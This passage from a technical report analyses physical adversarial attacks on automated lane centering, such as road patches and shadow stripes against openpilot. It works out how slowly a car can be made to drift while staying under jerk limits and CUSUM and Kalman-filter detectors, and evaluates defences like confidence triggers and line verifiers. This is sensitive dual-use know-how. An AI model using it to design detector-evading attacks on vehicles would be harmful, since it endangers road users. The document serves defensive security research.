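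| Actuated steering | Moves by up to 1.25° per frame | No, the limiter removes it |

The published results don't give the desired steering frame by frame, so how the attack begins is unknown. The camera in the miniature test stood still, so the two angles come from separate scenes and don't measure the change between two frames. In the experiments with recorded drives, the patch was only 7 m ahead of the car in the first frame. A real car would approach it from further away, and the bend might grow as the patch fills more of the image.

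The success times narrow down the possibilities. If the steering wheel turns at its maximum rate from the start, the lateral jerk at 29 m/s is the 9.1 m/s³ calculated earlier, and the sideways movement after t seconds is

y(t) = 9.1 · t³ / 6

The car then moves 0.735 m sideways in 0.79 s. On a local road at 45 mph, the same calculation gives 0.73 s for 0.285 m. The measured average of about 0.89 s is not much longer. If the steering wheel turned at a constant rate, that rate must have been roughly 60% of the maximum, and the desired angle must have stayed ahead of the actual angle.

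The published patch therefore moves the car gradually, but it probably changes the model's desired steering abruptly. At 29 m/s, a 25.4° change within one frame would mean a requested jerk of 184 m/s³. Spread evenly over one second, the same change would still mean 9.2 m/s³, above the 5 m/s³ limit that ISO recommends. A jerk check on the desired steering would probably have caught the patch on a highway, but the same check on the actuated steering might not have.

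### How far a car can drift inside the limits

An attacker who knows about such a check would aim for a weaker effect, so it matters how little steering is enough. Suppose a car drives straight along the centre of a straight highway lane. The vehicle enforces a lateral acceleration of at most 3 m/s² and a lateral jerk of at most 5 m/s³. The fastest way to the lane line, 0.735 m away, has two phases:

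1. The acceleration rises from 0 to 3 m/s² at 5 m/s³, which takes 0.6 s. The car moves 5 · 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 m sideways and reaches a sideways speed of 5 · 0.6² / 2 = 0.9 m/s.
2. The acceleration stays at 3 m/s². The remaining 0.555 m takes s seconds, where 0.9 · s + 1.5 · s² = 0.555, so s is about 0.38 s.

The total is 0.98 s. This is longer than the 0.76 s given earlier because the jerk here never exceeds 5 m/s³ at any moment, while ISO's averaging allows the acceleration to start with a sudden step.

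Adding the acceleration cap to the rate limit of 0.25° per step would also gain very little time. At 29 m/s, the car would reach the cap of 3 m/s² after 0.33 s, when it has moved about 5 cm sideways. It would then reach the line after 0.86 s instead of 0.79 s.

At the slow end, the constant lateral acceleration of 0.24 m/s² calculated earlier (0.235 before rounding) takes the car to the line in 2.5 s. At 29 m/s, a car has the same lateral acceleration on a bend with a radius of 29² / 0.235, or roughly 3.6 km, which most drivers would hardly notice. The steering wheel turns by 0.65°, less than the 0.9° that openpilot commanded in the miniature test without any attack.

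The table shows other combinations. It assumes that the full acceleration is present from the start.

| Extra lateral acceleration | Time to the highway lane line | Radius of the equivalent bend at 29 m/s | Steering-wheel angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s² | 0.7 s | 280 m | 8.3° |
| 1 m/s² | 1.2 s | 840 m | 2.8° |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.7 s | 1.7 km | 1.4° |
| 0.24 m/s² | 2.5 s | 3.6 km | 0.65° |
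| 0.1 m/s² | 3.8 s | 8.4 km | 0.28° |
| 0.05 m/s² | 5.4 s | 17 km | 0.14° |

The last two rows are too slow for the 2.5 s criterion.

A car that follows a false bend of 3.6 km radius behaves as it should on a real one. The desired and actuated angles agree, the jerk is tiny, and the car's offset from the detected lane centre stays near zero because the detected lane moves sideways with the car. To find the error, a check has to add up small deviations over time or use another source to establish that the road is straight.

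These numbers are calculated from the bicycle model and the limits, so they show what the limits permit rather than what the published patch did. Sato and colleagues' patch moved the car to the line in about 0.9 s, which on a highway would require a constant lateral acceleration of 1.8 m/s², more than seven times that of the slow drift.

It is an open question whether a patch could produce a small, steady bias. A slow attack is harder than a fast one because it needs a much longer stretch of road. At 29 m/s the car travels 73 m in 2.5 s, while the patches in the main experiment were 24 to 36 m long. The real lane lines also remain visible, so as the car moves off centre, the pattern has to outweigh a growing error signal that would steer it back.

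Weaker patterns did produce slower drift. When Sato and colleagues restricted the pattern to about half of the area, the attack succeeded in 94% of scenarios, and the average time for successful attacks rose from 0.89 s to 1.28 s. With 40% of the area, the success rate was 76% and that average was 1.63 s. On a highway, 1.63 s corresponds to a constant lateral acceleration of 0.55 m/s², which is more than twice the minimum but well within the range of ordinary bends.

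### Lane detectors under the same attacks

The type of lane detector makes a considerable difference, though standard accuracy scores are a poor guide to it. Sato and Chen compared four types, with one publicly available model for each:

- Segmentation models, such as SCNN, decide for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane line.
- Row-wise models, such as UltraFast, pick the position of each line in every row of the image.
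- Curve-fitting models, such as PolyLaneNet, output the coefficients of a curve. Openpilot's lane detector is of this type.
- Anchor-based models, such as LaneATT, start from straight template lines and adjust them.

Each model received two scores. The conventional score is accuracy, the share of points on the detected line that lie within 20 pixels of the true line. The second score comes from simulating 40 highway scenarios with the model connected to openpilot 0.7.0's steering controller. It measures how often the car moved 0.735 m in the attacker's intended direction within 2.5 s. The attacks in the table are a road patch designed with full knowledge of the model and a drawn line designed without that knowledge.

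| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with drawn line | Car left lane, patch | Car left lane, drawn line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 78% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 68% | 48% | 30% |

With the drawn line, LaneATT had the highest accuracy, but its car left the lane most often. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack, but it kept its car in the lane most often. Sato and Chen call the accuracy and lane-keeping rankings completely opposite, which describes LaneATT well but not UltraFast, which did poorly on both.

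The accuracy score weights all points on the line equally and ignores the direction of the error, but a controller depends more on the nearby part of the lane and on whether the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. SCNN had the highest accuracy under the patch attack, although its detected lines were heavily curved, the kind of error that steers a car out of its lane. An output check that counts moved points would have the same weakness, so the check should measure the effect on steering instead.

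PolyLaneNet's advantage also has limits. Its training made it favour straight lines, which helps on a mostly straight highway. When Sato and Chen tested lines designed against LaneATT on PolyLaneNet, the car left its lane in 90% of scenarios, compared with only 48% for lines designed against PolyLaneNet itself. It may therefore be harder to design an attack against PolyLaneNet than to mislead it. Openpilot 0.7.0 uses the same type of model, and a 36 m patch designed for it always succeeded.

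Without any attack, the simulated car moved more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path in 20% to 30% of clips for three of the models, and in 5% for PolyLaneNet. Part of this deviation comes from drivers who were not centred in their lane and from errors in the motion model. Even so, a slow-drift alarm would be useless on a system that drifts this often in normal driving, because most alarms would be unrelated to an attack.

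### Markings and patches against newer systems

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack on openpilot 0.9.5 that uses sunlight instead of a printed pattern. An object beside the road casts a shadow with two bright stripes in it, and the lane detector detects the stripes as lane markings. In one simulated scenario, the car drifted gradually into the oncoming lane and hit another vehicle. Longer stripes worked better, and 35 m stripes had an average success rate of 93% across the three scenarios.

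A single false stripe did not make the car leave the road in any of the scenarios. The car briefly followed the space between the stripe and a real marking, then went back to following the real lane or the kerb. It left the road only when there were two parallel stripes, which together looked like a complete lane.

The researchers also tested a Honda Civic with a comma 3X, comma.ai's driving device, on private ground. Openpilot detected first one stripe and then the other as a lane line, and steered the car between them into a cardboard barrier. This is a more complete physical test than the one with the Camry, because the car's camera recorded the false markings on the ground. However, the real markings were only 1.6 m apart, narrower than a Civic (about 1.8 m), so the test is weak evidence about driving in a normal lane.

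An attack that replaces the lines one at a time should be easier to detect than one that bends them smoothly. In the test with the Civic, the stripes were about 65 cm from the real markings. If one detected line moves by that distance, the calculated lane centre moves by about 33 cm. A car could not move sideways that far within a frame or two, so a check on lateral offset would flag the switch if it happened that quickly.

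The same work gives a rare measurement of how much a consistency check helps. Tracking the lines over several frames with a Kalman filter kept three lane detectors from accepting the false line in 58.5% to 68% of the cases where the attack had worked on a single frame. Changing the image was much less effective, and even extreme JPEG compression stopped only 39% to 45%. With the Kalman filter, 32% to 41.5% of the false lines still got through, plausibly because the stripes stay in place on the road and so look consistent from frame to frame.

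End-to-end planners that choose among scored candidate paths have a different weakness, the close rankings described earlier. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness in four planners. Barely visible changes to the front camera image made the planners choose paths that led to collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios, depending on the planner. The researchers also simulated patches on nearby vehicles, but not on the road.

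This kind of attack is unlikely to be gradual, because the plan switches from one complete path to another and successive plans can suddenly differ by metres. A plan-overlap score could flag the switch. Limits on curvature or acceleration probably would not, because the planner may also choose each candidate path in normal driving.

Other recent attacks target what a system recognises more than how it follows a lane. *PhysPatch* (2025) uses patches to mislead driving systems built on language models that also process images, for instance into recognising a stop sign. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses roadside interference against systems that build a map of the road while driving, and found no earlier physical attacks on such systems. Planning can take lane information from these maps, so a map error could bend the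 planned path much as a patch bends the detected lines.

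## Detecting slow drift by adding up small deviations

A false bend with a radius of 3.6 km adds only about 0.24 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which is too little for a test that compares a few frames to detect. Because this bias has the same size and direction on every frame, it accumulates when a check adds up the deviations, while random errors largely cancel.

In the calculations below, r(k) is the residual at frame k, and frames arrive at 20 Hz. For now, the residual is the lateral acceleration beyond what the road requires, positive to the left, with random noise of 0.2 m/s² (standard deviation). A car can't measure this quantity directly, and finding a substitute is harder than doing the statistics.

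### Tests that accumulate evidence

The simplest method averages the last n residuals and raises an alarm when the average is too large:

M(k) = (r(k) + r(k−1) + … + r(k−n+1)) / n

Averaging over one second (n = 20) reduces independent noise from 0.2 to 0.045 m/s², so a bias of 0.24 m/s² stands out clearly. But one window length has to suit every attack, and a window long enough to show a weak attack through the noise reacts late to a strong one.

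The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) has no fixed window. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + r(k) − b)

The test subtracts the allowance b on each frame. In normal driving the residual averages less than b, so S keeps falling back to zero. When S exceeds a threshold H, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero. This sum detects drift to the left. A second sum, with −r(k) in place of r(k), detects drift to the right.

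Many published detectors instead keep a single sum of the absolute values |r(k)|, which discards much of the evidence of slow drift. With the noise assumed here, |r| averages 0.16 m/s² without an attack and 0.18 m/s² with a constant bias of 0.1 m/s². The bias therefore adds only 0.02 m/s² per frame to the absolute sum, but the full 0.1 m/s² to the signed sum.

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two explanations of the data. If p0 is the probability density of a residual in normal driving and p1 its density under an attack, the test computes

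L(k+1) = L(k) + ln( p1(r(k)) / p0(r(k)) )

The sequential probability ratio test keeps a running sum L of the log-likelihood ratio between attack and normal driving. It raises an alarm when L reaches an upper limit A, declares the situation normal when L reaches a lower limit B, and otherwise waits for the next frame. For a false alarm probability α and a missed-attack probability β, the limits are approximately A = ln((1−β)/α) and B = ln(β/(1−α)). If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attack adds a constant μ to the deviation r(k) at frame k, each frame adds (μ/σ²)·(r(k) − μ/2) to L.

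With μ = σ = 0.2 m/s², α = 0.1% and β = 1%, A is 6.9. An attack of the expected size adds 0.5 per frame on average, so the alarm comes after about 14 frames, or 0.7 s. The μ/2 acts as an allowance, so a rule of thumb for CUSUM is to set b to half the smallest drift worth catching. A car has to keep monitoring after a verdict of "normal", so the test must restart each time. If it restarts at zero whenever the total would become negative, it is the same as CUSUM.

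### How far a car can drift before the alarm

Two facts follow from the CUSUM update rule when the residual is a constant a:

- If a is at most b, each frame adds a − b, which is zero or negative. The total stays at zero and the alarm never comes.
- If a is larger than b, the total after k frames is k·(a − b). It reaches the threshold after H/(a − b) frames.

With b = 0.1 m/s² and H = 2 m/s², a standard approximation gives about one false alarm an hour for the two sums together, if the noise is Gaussian and independent between frames. With frames 0.05 s apart, the alarm comes after t = 0.05·H/(a − b) seconds. By then the car has drifted ½·a·t² sideways.

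| Constant residual | Alarm after | Drift at the alarm | Time to the highway lane line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.25 s | 2 cm | 1.7 s |
| 0.24 m/s² | 0.7 s | 6 cm | 2.5 s |
| 0.13 m/s² | 3.3 s | 72 cm | 3.4 s |
| 0.12 m/s² | 5 s | 1.5 m | 3.5 s |
| 0.1 m/s² | never | no limit | 3.8 s |

For the slowest attack that meets the highway criterion, the test raises an alarm after the car has drifted 6 cm, but at 0.12 m/s² the car leaves its lane before the alarm.

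An attacker can do slightly better than a constant residual. As long as there is no alarm, the residuals over N frames can add up to at most H + N·b. Multiplying by the frame time gives the highest possible sideways speed, and integrating gives the greatest undetected drift after T seconds:

y(T) = 0.05·H·T + ½·b·T² = 0.1·T + 0.05·T²

The attack uses up the whole threshold in the first frame and then holds the residual at the allowance. A jerk check would flag that first frame, but spreading the same total over about 0.8 s would keep the jerk as low as in an ordinary bend and delay the car by only about 0.2 s.

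By this formula, the car needs at least 3.0 s to reach the highway lane line, compared with 0.98 s when only the ISO acceleration and jerk limits apply. After 2.5 s it has moved at most 0.56 m, so no undetected attack can meet the highway criterion. At 29 m/s, the attacker would also have to influence about 86 m of road, far more than the published patches cover. However, the local-road criterion is only 0.285 m, which an undetected attack can reach in 1.6 s.

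A single-frame test does much worse at the same false alarm rate. To limit false alarms to one an hour, it would need a threshold of about 0.87 m/s². A sustained residual just below that threshold moves the car to the lane line on a highway in 1.3 s.

In theory, raising H from 2 to 2.5 gives CUSUM far fewer false alarms, about one in 12 hours, and only reduces the minimum time to the highway line from 3.0 to 2.8 s. This assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Many roads slope sideways by about 2% for drainage, and an accelerometer registers this slope as a steady 0.2 m/s². A residual based on the accelerometer would raise an alarm after one second, even on a straight road. A residual based on speed multiplied by yaw rate doesn't have this problem.

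### Measuring a detector by the damage it allows

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used this kind of bound to compare detectors. They assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate is then 0% for every detector, so it can't be used to compare them. They instead plot the largest deviation this attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms.

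In a water-treatment testbed, researchers attacked a water-level sensor to make a tank overflow. With a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes kept the tank from overflowing during attacks of about 40 minutes. A single-frame test prevented overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. CUSUM also allowed less damage than the single-frame test on recorded data from a large water utility and in a simulated power grid.

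A more accurate model also slowed the attacker. When the target was the acidity of the water, the attacker needed less than 3 minutes to reach a harmful level against a linear model and more than 5 minutes against the best non-linear one. No model kept the water safe indefinitely, so the detector only delayed the harm. For a car, the delay is useful if it is longer than the driver or the vehicle needs to respond.

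An integral term in the steering controller, which adds up past errors and corrects them, wouldn't help against a road patch. The power-grid simulation compared a proportional controller with and without this term. When the attacker manipulated the actuator, the integral term brought the frequency back to 60 Hz. When the attacker falsified the sensor, both controllers ended up with the same long-term error, because they were responding to a false reading. A road patch has the same effect as a false sensor reading.

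### Physics-based detectors on drones, rovers and cars

In a survey of detectors for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds because a system's states follow physical laws. One type of detector uses these invariants to predict what a vehicle's sensors should read.

The control-invariant method from 2018 adds up the gap between a drone or ground robot's predicted and measured output over a fixed window. It predicts the output with a linear model, like the one that the Kalman filter described earlier uses to predict a car's motion, and estimates the model's matrices from a few recorded missions. For the roll angle of one drone, the window is 2.6 s and the alarm threshold is an accumulated error of 91°. The method was meant for corrupted sensor and actuator signals, and its scope excluded attacks on a vehicle's vision system.

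Such thresholds let attackers cause large deviations undetected. In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) attacked eight systems, three of them real vehicles. They tested the attacks against the control-invariant method and a detector based on an extended Kalman filter, which handles non-linear motion. By adding small errors to the GPS and gyroscope signals, they pushed the vehicles 8 to 15 m off course on missions of 35 to 50 m without an alarm. In simulation, the deviation grew almost linearly with distance, up to 160 m over 5 km.

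Under attack, a simulated rover deviated by 14 m over 50 m with its own threshold, but by only 4 m with another rover's much lower threshold. Dash and colleagues found that designers set thresholds high because the models fit poorly in some phases of a mission, such as landing. They suggest a separate threshold for each phase. A lane-centering check could likewise use different thresholds for straight roads, bends and merges, as long as an attacker can't choose which one applies. The attacks Dash and colleagues tested ran as malicious code on the vehicle, so their attacker was more powerful than one who can only place a patch.

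*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaces the linear equations with non-linear ones, using a bicycle model for ground vehicles, and estimates the unknown parameters from recorded data. An extended Kalman filter predicts each sensor's next reading, and a CUSUM test adds up the errors. Unlike the earlier test, CUSUM has no window that resets. Those resets had let weak attacks go unnoticed or delayed their detection.

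On a drone, their detector caught nearly every attack with a false alarm rate below 2%, while a linear model with a 3 s window needed a rate of about 40% to do the same. In a 20 s stealthy attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the linear detector crashed without an alarm, while the one with their detector sank slightly and recovered. Wind gusts caused false alarms in simulation until the researchers added a wind sensor to the model. Crosswinds could cause similar trouble for a car.

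Of the tests by Quinonez and colleagues, the one on a small car is the closest to lane centering. The car used its camera to follow a line, and the attack replaced the camera image, which shifted the measured distance to the line by 0.5 m. The monitor raised an alarm after 0.1 s and used 2% to 3% of the car's computing time. However, the attack began abruptly, so a simple jump test on the lane lines would probably have caught it too. They tested stealthy attacks only on the drone.

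*PID-Piper*, a later defense by Dash, Li and colleagues, is designed to keep the vehicle on its mission as well as detect the attack. It uses feed-forward control, which calculates commands in advance instead of only reacting to measured errors, so the vehicle doesn't overcorrect when a sensor gives false readings. Vehicles using it completed 83% of attacked missions and never crashed, while those using an earlier recovery method completed 13% and crashed or stalled in 37%. The researchers report no false alarms and about 7% extra processor load.

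The table shows what these experiments covered.

| Work | Tested on | Attack through a camera | Slow attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urbina and colleagues | Water plant, power-grid simulation | No | Yes |
| Dash and colleagues | Eight real and simulated drones and rovers | No | Yes |
| Quinonez and colleagues, drone | Real and simulated drone | No | Yes |
| Quinonez and colleagues, car | Small line-following car | Yes | No |
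| *PID-Piper* | Three real and three simulated robotic vehicles | Not reported | Yes |

None of them tested a slow attack on automated lane centering. Research on full-size cars has mostly dealt with position estimates. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) used false GPS signals to attack self-driving software that combines several sensors to find the car's position. Its method for choosing attack settings succeeded over 80% of the time on average, so combining sensors doesn't by itself stop an attacker from moving the estimate.

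*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, the 2026 paper described earlier, uses a Kalman filter that tracks lateral offset and tests each frame separately. A simplified calculation shows how much a test that accumulates errors could help. Suppose the filter corrects its estimate by a tenth of the prediction error on each frame, and the error in lateral offset normally has a standard deviation of 5 cm. The paper's threshold of 16.3 then allows an error of about 20 cm. An attack that shifts the measured lane centre by 2 cm per frame settles at that error, so the car can reach the highway line in 1.8 s without an alarm. A CUSUM test with an allowance of 5 cm would limit the steady shift to 0.5 cm per frame. The car would then need about 7 s to reach the line, or slightly less because the test's threshold allows a small head start.

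### Command against motion

All these limits assume that the residual reflects the attack, which depends on what the check compares. Most of the detectors above compare a vehicle's commands with its measured motion. For steering, the comparison is

r(k) = v·ω(k) − v²·κ(k)

where v is the speed, ω the measured yaw rate and κ the curvature that the steering command should produce. The result is large if the steering motor fails, if someone inserts false commands after the policy, or if someone tampers with the yaw sensor.

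When a road patch causes the slow drift at 29 m/s, the CUSUM total stays near zero until the car has left the road, because the car carries out the policy's command correctly. The policy commands a lateral acceleration of 0.24 m/s², and the yaw sensor measures the 0.46° per second that this requires. A larger allowance or a better vehicle model does not make the check detect the drift.

A check can also include the lane position from the camera, as the 2026 filter and the small car did. A model that assumes a straight lane would leave an acceleration of 0.24 m/s² unexplained on the false bend, but it would also leave 1.7 m/s² unexplained on a real bend of 500 m radius. The allowance would therefore have to be at least seven times as large as the attack. If the model accounts for the lane's curvature, that curvature normally comes from the same camera image, so the false bend would leave no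 unexplained acceleration.

### Recent outputs as the reference

Comparing the policy's output with its own recent outputs requires no vehicle model, but as with the running median, the attack gradually becomes part of the reference. Suppose the check subtracts the average of the last 20 outputs, and an attack abruptly starts adding a constant 0.235 m/s² to each output. The residual starts at 0.235 and shrinks to zero over the following second as attacked frames fill the average. With b = 0.1 and H = 2, the CUSUM total peaks at 0.84 and then falls, so the check never raises an alarm. With a correct reference, it would raise one in 0.74 s.

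A longer average delays the problem but makes every real bend look like an attack. At 29 m/s, a ten-second average covers 290 m of road, and the curvature at the start of that stretch is a poor predictor of the curvature at the end.

Models that carry information from one frame to the next, as openpilot's do, are harder to check because the attack also changes the network's memory. Once a false bend has entered this memory, later outputs can be smooth and consistent because they continue the same error. Running the network a second time with its memory cleared would remove that influence, but the input image would still contain the patch.

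### Lane lines compared over a long distance

The road itself makes a better reference, because it doesn't move. Before a patch is close enough to affect the lane detector, the camera may already have recorded the real lines on that stretch of road. A check can store those lines, move them into the car's current position, and compare them with the lines it detects now. Suppose that since the old detection the car has moved dx forward and dy to the left, and has turned left by a small angle ψ. The old line l_old then predicts

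l̂(x) = l_old(x + dx) − dy − ψ·x

This check extends the frame-to-frame comparison to a few seconds. False lines in consecutive frames can agree almost perfectly, but a two-second check compares the current false line with one that the detector produced before the attack.

In the slow drift at 29 m/s, the car travels 58 m in two seconds and moves 0.47 m to the left. The lane lines stored two seconds earlier place the real lane centre 0.47 m to the car's right, while the current detection shows the car in the middle of its lane. Twenty metres further ahead, the two lane centres are 0.85 m apart, but the stored lines would have to be accurate at 78 m to show this.

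Several errors limit this method. The table shows how small errors affect the comparison after 58 m, assuming a 512-pixel-wide image that covers 50° and a camera 1.2 m above the road.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Misplacement of the lane centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant error in the yaw sensor | 0.1° per second | 0.10 m |
| Car moving slightly sideways, as in a crosswind | 0.1° | 0.10 m |
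| Lane detection in the old image | 1 pixel | 0.11 m |
| Camera tilted up or down, on a bend of 500 m radius | 0.1° | 0.3 m |

On a straight road, the first three errors combine to about 0.18 m if they are independent. The 0.47 m drift is 2.6 times as large. If the combined error were Gaussian, it would exceed 0.47 m in just under 1% of comparisons, which is too often for an alarm based on a single comparison. Adding up many comparisons reduces the detection error because that error changes from image to image.

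Accumulation doesn't help with a constant error in the yaw sensor. At 29 m/s, an error of 0.1° per second looks like a lateral acceleration of 0.05 m/s², and the displacements from both grow with the square of time. The allowance therefore has to be larger than 0.05 m/s², however long the comparison lasts. Measuring the sensor's output while the car stands still and subtracting it would remove most of this error.

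Real bends are a problem mainly because of the camera's tilt. A small tilt changes the estimated distance to every point on the road, here by almost 5 m. This doesn't move the estimated lane centre on a straight road, but on a bend it puts the points on a different curve. The tilt also makes the lane look about 8% too wide, so a check could use the lane width to correct the error, as long as the detected width is genuine. A hill crest or a truck ahead can also hide the road, and a lane detector may then extrapolate the lines. The check should therefore use stored lines only where the detector had clear evidence of them.

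No published work seems to have tested the comparison of stored and current lane lines against a road patch. The closest measurement is for the shadow attack, where tracking the lines over several frames still let through more than 30% of the false ones. If the detector already misreads a marking from 80 m away, the stored and current lines contain the same false bend, so the comparison finds no difference.

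## Comparing detected lanes with a second source of evidence

A policy's outputs can be the same for a false bend as for a real one, so a check needs a second source of evidence about where the lane is. The best kind is an independent reference, which is lane or position information that the attack does not affect. Proposed sources range from the attacked network's own confidence to maps and other sensors.

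In the road test with the Toyota Camry, Sato and colleagues fed openpilot a sequence of false lane lines. Its lane departure warning was available but did not trigger in any of the ten attacked runs. The warning uses the same lane detector as the steering, so as the car followed the false lane, its measured distance to the lines stayed normal. This result was nearly guaranteed because the researchers replaced the detector's output directly. A warning with its own camera and detector would have kept receiving correct lines. A real patch on the road, though, would also appear in the second camera's images, and a patch designed for one detector often works on another.

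### The network's own confidence

Many lane detectors output a confidence score for each line, so this signal needs no extra hardware. In openpilot 0.7.0, the score indicates how likely the line is to exist. In the simulations by Liang and colleagues, the scores for both lines fell sharply when the car was still about 10 m from the patch and had not started to deviate, which gives about half a second of warning at 20 m/s. The scores stayed almost stable when there was no patch or the pattern was too weak to have an effect.

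The same researchers then built a mitigation around this signal. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, let openpilot drive as usual while its overall confidence is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the system does the following on each frame:

1. It takes the lane lines with the highest confidence from a cache of the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 s.
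2. It estimates the uncertainty of each of the 192 points on a line. The network already outputs one variance per point, which reflects noise in the image. The system adds a second variance, which reflects gaps in the network's training. To get it, the system runs the network 20 times on the same frame, randomly switching off 20% of the units in some layers each time, and measures how much the results differ.
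3. It moves every point towards the middle of the lane by one standard deviation. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two shifted lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a roughly triangular safe area.
4. It computes a cautious path b(x) from the shifted lines, giving more weight to the less uncertain line, and mixes it with the path o(x) that openpilot would normally have used.
5. It brakes as hard as the system allows if the car is going faster than a set minimum speed.

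With q as the overall confidence, between 0 and 1, the mixture in the fourth step is

d(x) = (1 − q) · b(x) + q · o(x)

At a confidence of 0.2, the cautious path therefore makes up 80% of the result. The steering controller also uses the shifted lines as soft boundaries. (The paper's pseudocode for the path has the threshold test the wrong way round. The text and the main algorithm agree with the description here.)

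In the LGSVL simulator at 20 m/s, the patches moved the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways and the modified version 0.1 to 0.4 m. The reduction was between 55% and 90%, depending on the patch. On recorded highway images, the deviation fell by about 67%, from more than 1.5 m. The recordings fixed the car's speed, so braking can't explain that improvement. In the simulator, braking probably helped as well, because the same steering angle causes less lateral acceleration at lower speed.

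A deviation of 0.4 m keeps a car inside a highway lane, but it would count as a successful attack on a local road, where 0.285 m is enough to reach the line.

The cache can help only briefly. Once confidence has been low for 0.35 s, all seven stored frames come from the attack, and at 20 m/s the car has travelled 7 m. One simulation used a 96 m patch, which takes 4.8 s to cross at that speed. For most of that time, the car has to rely on the cautious path and braking.

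False alarms are the bigger practical problem. Worn paint, glare and snow can also lower confidence, and Jiao and colleagues don't report how often the threshold would trigger on ordinary roads. In their tests without an attack, the modified system stayed in the centre of its lane, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever the markings fade endangers the traffic behind it.

They also did not test an attacker who knows about the trigger. The patch comes from the method of Sato and colleagues, whose objective does not reward high confidence, so the fall in confidence is a side effect. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could add that reward, because the same network produces both the scores and the lines. This may make the patch weaker or more visible, since the same grey pixels would also have to keep confidence high, but nobody has measured by how much. If confidence stays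 above the threshold, none of the five steps takes place.

The estimated uncertainty has the same weakness. The safe area lies between the detected lines, so if the network is confidently wrong, it lies between two false lines. An attacker who only wants cars to brake hard could also use the trigger itself, with a pattern that lowers the network's confidence. Such a pattern is probably easier to design than one that changes their steering.

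### Looking for paint under the detected line

A car can check detected lanes with a second, much smaller network rather than relying on the lane detector's own score. This network examines the image along each detected line and decides whether there is really a marking. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* describes such a verifier. The verifier uses the same camera image as the detector, so it is independent only in its training and task.

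The verifier straightens each detected line by fitting a curve through its points, cutting a short row of pixels across the curve at each point, and stacking the rows into a 128-by-40-pixel image. Every line then looks like a vertical strip, regardless of perspective or road curvature. A three-layer network classifies the strip as real or fake. The researchers trained it on true lines from TuSimple, a public collection of road images, and on artificial fakes that start on a real line and drift away from it with distance. The check added about 3 ms of processing per frame.

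They tested it with the lane detector LaneNet and three kinds of attack. In the bounded attack, every pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range. The other two could change pixels without limit, but only within a square. One used a fixed square of 100 by 100 pixels, like a sticker on the lens, and the other used a square that shrinks with distance, like a patch on the road.

They also tested adaptive versions of the attacks, in which the attacker knows about the verifier. After fooling the lane detector, the attacker adjusts the pixels in the straightened strip until the verifier accepts it, then copies the changes back into the image. With a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of real lines, the verifier caught 96% of fake lines from the plain bounded attack and 90% from the adaptive one. It caught about 98% or more from the patches.

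A stricter limit on false alarms makes the verifier miss far more. The table shows the share of fake lines it missed:

| Real lines wrongly flagged | Bounded, plain | Bounded, adaptive | Fixed square, adaptive | Road square, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

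At 20 frames a second and two lines per frame, the verifier would wrongly flag 7,200 lines an hour with a false-positive rate of 5%. With a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 1,440 and miss half of the adaptive bounded fakes. A car would have to combine many frames before acting on the result, but the tests used only single images.

The tests probably make the verifier look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, the adaptive attack works in separate stages because the straightening step prevents the attacker from optimising everything at once. Repeating the stages up to four times made the attack slightly weaker, and the researchers suggest a single-stage attack as future work. Second, the patches were small. The square on the road was equivalent to about 0.9 by 0.9 m, whereas the dirty road patches were 5.4 m wide and at least 24 m long. The small squares changed the detected lines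 only nearby and never gave the attacker control of the whole scene.

The large patch leaves the real lines visible, which should help a verifier. In the slow drift, with 0.24 m/s² of extra lateral acceleration, the false lines beside the car are 15 cm from the real ones after about 1.1 s. This is roughly the width of a marking, so from then on the strip is centred on dirt or asphalt. The car would take another 1.4 s to reach the highway lane line, which gives the verifier about 28 frames of evidence.

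Attacks that produce something resembling a marking are harder for this method to detect, because the strip then contains a bright stripe. A small network trained on paint and on lines that drift off the paint may well accept that stripe. The shadow attack creates such stripes with sunlight. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, 83.6% of the people surveyed failed to detect the adversarial patterns.

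### Using lane lines to check the car's position

Driverless cars usually steer by localization, which means estimating their position on a detailed map from satellite positioning, inertial sensors and LiDAR. False GPS signals can push this estimate sideways, and when the car corrects the apparent error, it physically drifts the other way. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* describes LD3, a defence against this attack that checks the position estimate against the lane lines detected by the camera.

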